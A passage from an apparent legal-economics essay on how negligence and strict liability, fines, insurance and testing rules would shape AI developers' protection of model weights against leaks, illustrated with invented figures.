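### Whether the missing tests caused the harm

None of these texts makes a developer pay for a thief's deliberate attack, so the family would have to rely on negligence, and they would want to tell the jury that the developer never tested its model. The developer could reasonably reply that the missing tests did not cause the death. Tests measure what a model can do but don't secure the server that holds it, so the contractor could have copied a thoroughly tested model just as easily.

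Testing does not directly stop theft, but a developer can use the results to judge how much protection a model needs. Under one common account of negligence, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes is disputed, a developer is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose, using invented figures, that requiring a second approver for every copy and limiting outgoing data would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, these precautions would save 1 percent of the damage a stolen copy would do. If that damage is $50 million, they save $500,000 a year, which is less than they cost. If it is $5 billion, they save $50 million a year, and a developer that goes without them is careless. The developer would find out which case applies by testing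 the model.

The family therefore argues that proper tests would have revealed that the model was good at hacking, that the developer would then have tightened its security, and that the tighter security would have stopped the contractor. *Stevens* supports the second step, since the duty grows with the risk. Some developers' policies also support it, because they promise stronger protection for more dangerous models.

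The developer can dispute each step of the argument. If it had stored the weights under its strictest controls from the start, test results would not have changed how it protected them. If the contractor copied the files the day after training ended, no test could have finished in time. The tests might also have missed the ability that the stranger used, although the attack is some evidence that competent tests would have found it.

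The family may do better to argue that the developer should have guarded against the worst until it knew more. In the same example, suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the model could do $5 billion of damage and a 90 percent chance that it could do $50 million. The expected damage is $545 million, so the precautions would save about $5.5 million a year, still more than they cost. On those numbers, the developer was careless to leave them out even before it ran any tests. The claim is then about how the developer stored the weights, and the family doesn't have to prove what the tests would have shown.

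The lack of testing could also have caused harm after the theft. A developer that knows its model can break into hospital systems can warn hospitals and help them fix the weaknesses it exploits. Without tests, a developer can only report that a model of unknown ability has leaked. If the attack came weeks after the leak, the family could argue that a specific warning would have saved the patient. That argument would succeed only if the court accepted that the developer had a duty to warn and that the hospital would have acted on the warning.

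## What liability for leaks would lead developers to do

A developer decides how well to protect its weights long before a court or regulator examines a leak, weighing the cost of protection against what a leak would cost it. Economists' standard model of this kind of decision simplifies a great deal, but it helps show how large a penalty must be to change a developer's security, and why some rules that look strict would mostly change when the developer runs its tests.

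### The economics of accidents

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell compared how well the two main rules of accident law lead people to reduce losses. He assumed that people care only about their average gains and losses, and that courts cost nothing to run.

In the simplest version of the model, set out in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a company spends x on precautions against an accident that would do harm h. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of spending, x*, minimizes that sum.

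Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, however careful it was. Its own expected cost is therefore also x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*. Under negligence it pays h only if it spent less than the court's standard of care. If the court sets that standard at x*, a company that meets it pays only x*, while one that spends slightly less is liable for the whole harm, so the company again chooses x*.

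A court only has to measure the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also work out what x* was and how much care the company took, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence.

They also differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether, or how often, to carry out the activity.

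### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Nobody has reliable estimates of how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do, and real attackers may try harder when the weights are more valuable.

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million a year on protection and face a 10 percent chance of a leak that year, spend $80 million and face a 4 percent chance, or spend $200 million and face a 1 percent chance. A leak costs the developer $300 million, mainly in business lost to rivals, and costs other people $2 billion. The developer's expected cost for the year is its spending plus the chance of a leak multiplied by the part of the loss it bears.

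| Protection | Bears its own loss only | Own loss and a $1 million fine | Own loss and a $20 million fine | Bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (10% chance) | **$50 million** | **$50.1 million** | **$52 million** | $250 million |
| $80 million (4% chance) | $92 million | $92.04 million | $92.8 million | **$172 million** |
| $200 million (1% chance) | $203 million | $203.01 million | $203.2 million | $223 million |

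The lowest cost in each column is in bold. If the invented developer bears only its own loss, it buys weak protection, the cheapest level. The most it would owe for a first violation is $1 million in New York and $20 million under SB 1047. These fines add at most $2 million to the expected cost of weak protection, while the middle level costs $60 million more. The developer moves to the middle level only when it bears everyone's losses.

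The middle level costs $60 million more than the cheapest and cuts the chance of a leak by six percentage points. It is worth buying only if a leak would cost the developer more than $1 billion, since 6 percent of $1 billion is $60 million. The developer already bears $300 million, so the law would have to add more than $700 million per leak, or 70 percent of the invented developer's annual revenue. The top level costs another $120 million and cuts the chance by three more points, so it is worth buying only if a leak would cost the developer more than $4 billion.

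A regulator that checks security before a leak could use a much smaller fine than one that acts only after a leak. Weak protection saves the developer $42 million a year ($92 million minus $50 million). A yearly fine above $42 million would outweigh that saving if inspectors always caught weak protection, but it would have to be above $84 million if they caught it half the time. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would allow fines of $1 million a day for a first violation, which would reach $42 million in six weeks.

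### The same developer under negligence

If courts treat the middle level as reasonable care, a developer that buys it is not liable to the victims, so it spends $80 million and expects to lose $12 million of its own, a total of $92 million. At the cheapest level it is also liable to the victims, and its expected cost is $250 million. The developer chooses the middle level, as it would under strict liability, but that choice lowers its expected cost by $158 million instead of $78 million.

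That advantage depends on the courts choosing the right standard. If they followed a careless industry in accepting the cheapest level as reasonable, the developer would stay at that level, at a cost of $50 million. If they demanded the top level, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, bringing its expected total to $203 million. It would do better to stay at the middle level and pay for any leaks, for a total of $172 million. Shavell finds the same general pattern, in which companies meet a standard that is too low and ignore one that is far too high.

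Courts can also misjudge how careful a company was. Companies then tend to spend more than x*, because a little extra care may greatly reduce the chance that a court wrongly finds them negligent. In this example, the developer would not pay for the top level of care even if courts always found the middle level negligent, because the levels are too far apart.

Under negligence, a careful developer's victims bear an expected loss of $80 million a year, which is 4 percent of $2 billion. Suppose the model earns the developer $120 million a year before the costs of protecting it and of losing it in a leak. Under negligence these costs are $92 million, so the developer keeps the model. Under strict liability the developer also pays the victims' $80 million, which raises its costs to $172 million, so it would delete the model or wait until protection became cheaper.

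Whether deleting the model would be a good result depends on how much others benefit from it. If customers and researchers gained $100 million a year beyond what they paid, the model would be worth $220 million a year in all, and society would be better off if the developer kept it. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on this ground. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) rejects the courts' practice of reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and recommends a subsidy where an activity benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate such a subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses.

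His objection is weaker against liability for leaks than against liability for misuse by customers. He imagines a developer that stops its model from writing useful code because a few users might turn the code into a weapon. Liability limited to leaks would give the developer no reason to do this, since restricting what the model does for customers doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights. Such liability would still make powerful models more expensive to build and keep.

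Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law can cover the choice to take a risk in the first place. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a judge in Britain's House of Lords, then the country's highest court, wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket where it creates a substantial risk. A jury might similarly find it careless to keep a model that nobody could protect. But judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, often out of deference to social custom or to lawmakers.

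### Leaks nobody traces and debts nobody can pay

Liability is often weakened because some defendants are never brought to court and others cannot pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, calls the first kind the "disappearing defendant" and the second the "judgment proof" defendant.

In the example, suppose strict liability applies but victims trace their losses to the leak only with probability q. The developer then expects to bear $300 million plus q times $2 billion, which reaches the $1 billion threshold when q is 35 percent. Below that, the developer goes back to the cheapest protection. Under negligence, it does so only when q is below 21 percent, because buying the middle level of protection frees it from liability completely.

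If a government steals weights quietly, the chance that the developer is held liable might be close to zero. When a contractor posts the files publicly, the leak is known, but a hospital still has to show that its attacker used those files. Courts usually require it to show that this is more likely than not. When nobody can tell which of a group of similar attacks used the leaked model, every hospital could win if 60 percent of them did, but none could if only 30 percent did. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the developer would pay each hospital 30 or 60 percent of its loss. The developer's total payment would then roughly match the losses from attacks that used the leaked model, provided that the court could estimate the share.

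Another remedy is to raise the damages when a victim succeeds. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance that a court holds the injurer liable. If victims succeed one time in four, a developer that caused $2 billion of harm would owe $8 billion when held liable. The higher damages restore the developer's incentives only if it can pay them.

Suppose the developer can pay victims at most $600 million. Under strict liability, a leak then costs it $900 million, including its own loss of $300 million. That total is below the threshold, so the developer chooses the cheapest protection, which has an expected cost of $110 million, compared with $116 million for the middle level. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

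Negligence works better than strict liability here too. The developer would still choose the middle level of protection, which costs it $92 million, over weak protection, with which it would expect to pay $110 million. It would make that choice under negligence as long as it could pay victims more than $420 million, but under strict liability only if it could pay more than $700 million.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches a different conclusion for precautions that cost money, as most security does. A company that may go bankrupt buys such precautions partly at its victims' expense, because they can't collect money it has already spent. Under strict liability, this works as a discount on precautions and can lead to more care than negligence would. In the example, the discount is only $3.2 million at the middle level and $2 million at the cheapest, which is too little to change the result.

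Even negligence liability may not lead developers to take enough care against a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Safety measures costing $10 million would leave a 1 percent risk of that damage, measures costing $50 million would leave 0.5 percent, and measures costing $200 million would leave 0.1 percent. He argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant reason to adopt the two stronger sets of measures.

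On his figures, that works for only one of them. With the weakest measures, the developer expects to pay at most $60 million, which is the $10 million plus 1 percent of the $5 billion it has to lose. It would spend $50 million to avoid that, but not $200 million. When everyone's losses are counted, the $200 million option is by far the cheapest, with an expected cost of $400 million compared with more than $2 billion for the weakest. A developer that cared about its reputation or the victims might still choose it.

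A developer's inability to pay can also affect what it does after a leak. Ramakrishnan points out that a company expecting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and may take bigger risks hoping to earn enough to survive. A developer in that position might rush its next model to market before improving the security that failed.

### Hiding a leak

Heavier liability gives a developer a stronger reason to keep a theft quiet, especially if the thief wants secrecy too. Suppose the developer in the example can pay in full and discovers such a theft. It will pay the whole $2 billion if it reports the theft, but only $500 million on average if it stays silent, because the harm is traced to it one time in four. A $1 million fine for failing to report would be too small to change its decision.

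Lawmakers could charge developers less if they report a leak. But the discount would have to exceed 75 percent to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. A discount that large would also weaken protection against leaks, because any discount above 65 percent would bring the cost of a leak below $1 billion and lead the developer to go back to the cheapest protection.

The law could avoid this by also making developers pay more if they conceal a theft. If a developer paid $1 billion when it reported the theft, and more than $4 billion if caught concealing it, reporting would be cheaper and the middle level of protection would still be the best choice. Any discount for reporting should come out of a penalty owed to the state, so that it doesn't reduce the victims' compensation.

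The threat of $4 billion in liability does little to deter a developer that can pay only $600 million. If reporting would cost it all $600 million, staying silent would cost it an expected $150 million. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for some catastrophic harms, for example when the company had not hired independent investigators. Executives cannot pay billions either, but they would have their own money at stake when deciding whether to hire investigators.

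He also suggests extra damages against a developer that did not take reasonable steps to discover a harmful incident. Without such a rule, a penalty for concealing known thefts would give developers a reason not to look for thefts or keep access logs.

### Avoiding tests and outside testers

Liability may also lead a developer to avoid learning about its model's dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may choose not to investigate or document risks for fear of helping a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan adds that if evidence shows a company knew of a danger, it can face punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

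A developer has more reason to test its models if it bears the harm that a leak does to others. Suppose that half of all untested models would do $4 billion of harm to others if they leaked, and half would do none. The average harm is still $2 billion, so a developer that bears all of it gives an untested model the middle level of protection, at an expected cost of $172 million a year. If tests showed which kind of model it had, it would give a dangerous one the top level, for $243 million, and a harmless one the cheapest, for $50 million. The average expected cost would fall to $146.5 million, so the tests are worth $25.5 million a year. A developer that bears only its own loss would choose the cheapest protection either way, so the tests are worth nothing to it for security purposes, and they might be used against it in court.

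Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at best. Victims would no longer need to prove what the developer knew, but juries would still award more against a developer that knew of the danger. Holding evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm would also cost the developer more, since it would have to pay even if it had been careful. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also consider letting a developer cite its investigation as evidence of care.

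Outside testers sometimes need their own copy of the weights. If lending a copy adds half a percentage point to the chance of a leak, the expected cost is $11.5 million a year for a developer that bears the whole loss and $1.5 million for one that bears only its own. Strict liability would therefore lead developers to lend fewer copies, or to let testers use the model only on the developer's servers. These restrictions make a leak less likely but may limit what the testers can examine.

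Under negligence, the developer could lend a copy after checking the tester properly. In an example from Ramakrishnan, an insider has compromised a tester's operations, and the developer would have discovered this if it had looked. The developer could be liable for failing to look, but not for a compromise that a careful check would have missed. If the law instead made the developer liable for every lapse by a tester, the developer would have a reason to supervise small testers that could never pay for a leak themselves.

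### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could help when a developer cannot pay victims in full. Developers are unlikely to buy enough voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. The developer that can pay victims $600 million would need $2 billion of cover. At the middle level of protection, a fair premium would be $80 million a year, and 70% of it would cover such losses.

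If the law required full insurance and the insurer could see how well the developer protected its weights, the premium would be $200 million at the cheapest level of protection, $80 million at the middle level and $20 million at the top. The developer would then face the same costs as if it could pay all the damages itself, and would choose the middle level. If the insurer couldn't see how well the weights were protected, it would charge the same premium at every level, and the developer would choose the cheapest.

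Shavell expects insurers to do better with precautions they can easily verify, such as installed safety devices, than with how people behave. An insurer could check that hardware limits how fast data leaves a building, but would find it harder to check that staff always read each other's requests to copy weights before approving them.

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually insist on a cap and may be unable to price catastrophes that have never happened. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up compulsory insurance for American nuclear power, as a precedent for such legislation.

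### Five rules for an untested model

Legislators have at least five options for dealing with leaks of untested models. They could adopt a deemed release rule, with or without a defence for developers that took due care. They could impose a separate security duty that applies however much testing the model has had. They could also require testing before a developer uses a model internally, or reduce penalties for developers that report leaks promptly. The table applies each rule to the contractor's theft in the invented case, a leak that the developer stages, and a developer that planned to publish its weights anyway.

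| Rule | The contractor's theft | A staged leak | A planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed release without fault | A breach, however good the security | Blaming a thief gains nothing | Same penalty as publishing untested weights |
| Deemed release with a due-care defence | A breach unless the developer proves due care | The developer must fake a theft that careful security could not stop | A breach unless the developer proves due care |
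| Separate security duty | A breach only if security was inadequate | May replace a testing penalty with a smaller one | Protects the weights until the tests are done |
| Testing before internal use | No breach if the developer only trained and evaluated the model | Little left to evade if the tests are done | Tests may come earlier |
| Lower penalties for prompt reports | Authorities may learn sooner | A fake theft might earn a discount | An honest report costs little |

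#### Deemed release

A developer can escape liability under deemed release without fault, which looks like the toughest of these rules, by testing early instead of improving its security. Suppose the penalty for releasing an untested model is $2 billion, testing early costs an extra $10 million, and the model would otherwise stay untested all year. Without early tests, the developer faces the costs in the last column of the first table and chooses the middle level of protection for $172 million. With early tests, a leak breaks no rule, so the cheapest protection costs $60 million in all and the middle level $102 million.

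The developer tests early and keeps the cheapest protection. The chance of a leak is still 10 percent, and a tested model can be just as dangerous as an untested one if it leaks. The developer could give likely targets a more specific warning, but the rule would not make the weights any harder to steal.

A due-care defence would spare a developer that lost its weights to an elite spy agency despite excellent security. But the developer could avoid needing the defence by testing early, for a total of $60 million, instead of qualifying for it by buying the middle level of security, for a total of $92 million. It would choose the security over early tests only if the tests themselves cost more than $42 million.

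The result changes if the law also forbids releasing a model that fails its tests, as New York's 2025 text did for models that posed an unreasonable risk. Leaking a tested and dangerous model would still be a breach, so the developer would have a reason to protect it. But the developer would get little credit for having tested, and the results would be evidence against it. Neither effect would matter much at today's penalties, because a $20 million penalty adds only $2 million to the expected cost of weak protection, less than the early tests cost.

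#### A separate security duty

Under a security duty, a developer cannot avoid protecting the weights by doing something else. If it is liable for the full harm when its security was inadequate, it buys the middle level of security whether or not it has tested the model.

The weakness of penalizing inadequate security less than open publication is that a developer could stage a leak. Few would, since in the example a leak costs the developer itself $300 million. But a developer that wants its weights to be public would lose almost nothing from a leak. If publishing untested weights openly would cost it $20 million and inadequate security only $1 million, it could save up to $19 million by staging a leak and blaming a thief.

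A due-care defence makes that story harder to tell. A developer that claims its security was poor loses the defence, while one that claims its security was excellent has to explain how the thief got past it, and that explanation may conflict with an access log held by an outside firm. A law with only a security duty could achieve something similar by treating the developer as having released the weights unless it can show how they got out. An honest developer with poor records might then be held liable for a release it never made, though it could avoid that by keeping better records.

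#### Testing before internal use

SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text both required developers to test a model before most internal use. This rule shortens the period in which a company relies on an untested model, and gives the company the information it needs to choose how to protect the weights. But a model can still go untested between the end of training and its first use. The contractor took the weights during that period, unless the developer was already using the model.

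A testing deadline tied to the end of training would close most of the gap, though it would not help if someone stole the weights before the tests could be finished. The deadline would improve security only if the developer had some other reason to act on the results, such as a duty to strengthen security as the danger increases.

#### Lower penalties for prompt reports

A discount for prompt reports works only with a large penalty, since half off a $1 million fine saves the developer $500,000. It also needs an exception for staged leaks, because a developer that stages a leak knows when it happened and can always report on time. A regulator could give the discount provisionally and withdraw it if the developer turned out to have staged the leak.

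#### Weights that the developer meant to publish

Damages are hardest to set when the developer had planned to publish the weights after testing them. If the tests would have gone well and led to publication in April, a leak in February adds only two months of harm. If the tests would have led the developer to keep the weights private, the leak caused all the harm. At the time of the leak, nobody knows which is true, but an independent evaluator could finish the tests afterwards, and a court could use the results.

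Before a leak, the developer has to guess whether the tests would stop publication. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they would, the two months of earlier access would do no extra harm, and the developer itself loses nothing from a leak. The expected harm from a leak is then $200 million, and the cheapest protection costs society $40 million a year, compared with $88 million for the middle level. On these numbers, strong protection is not worth buying for weights that the developer will almost certainly give away. It becomes worth buying if the chance that the tests would stop publication rises above 50 percent.
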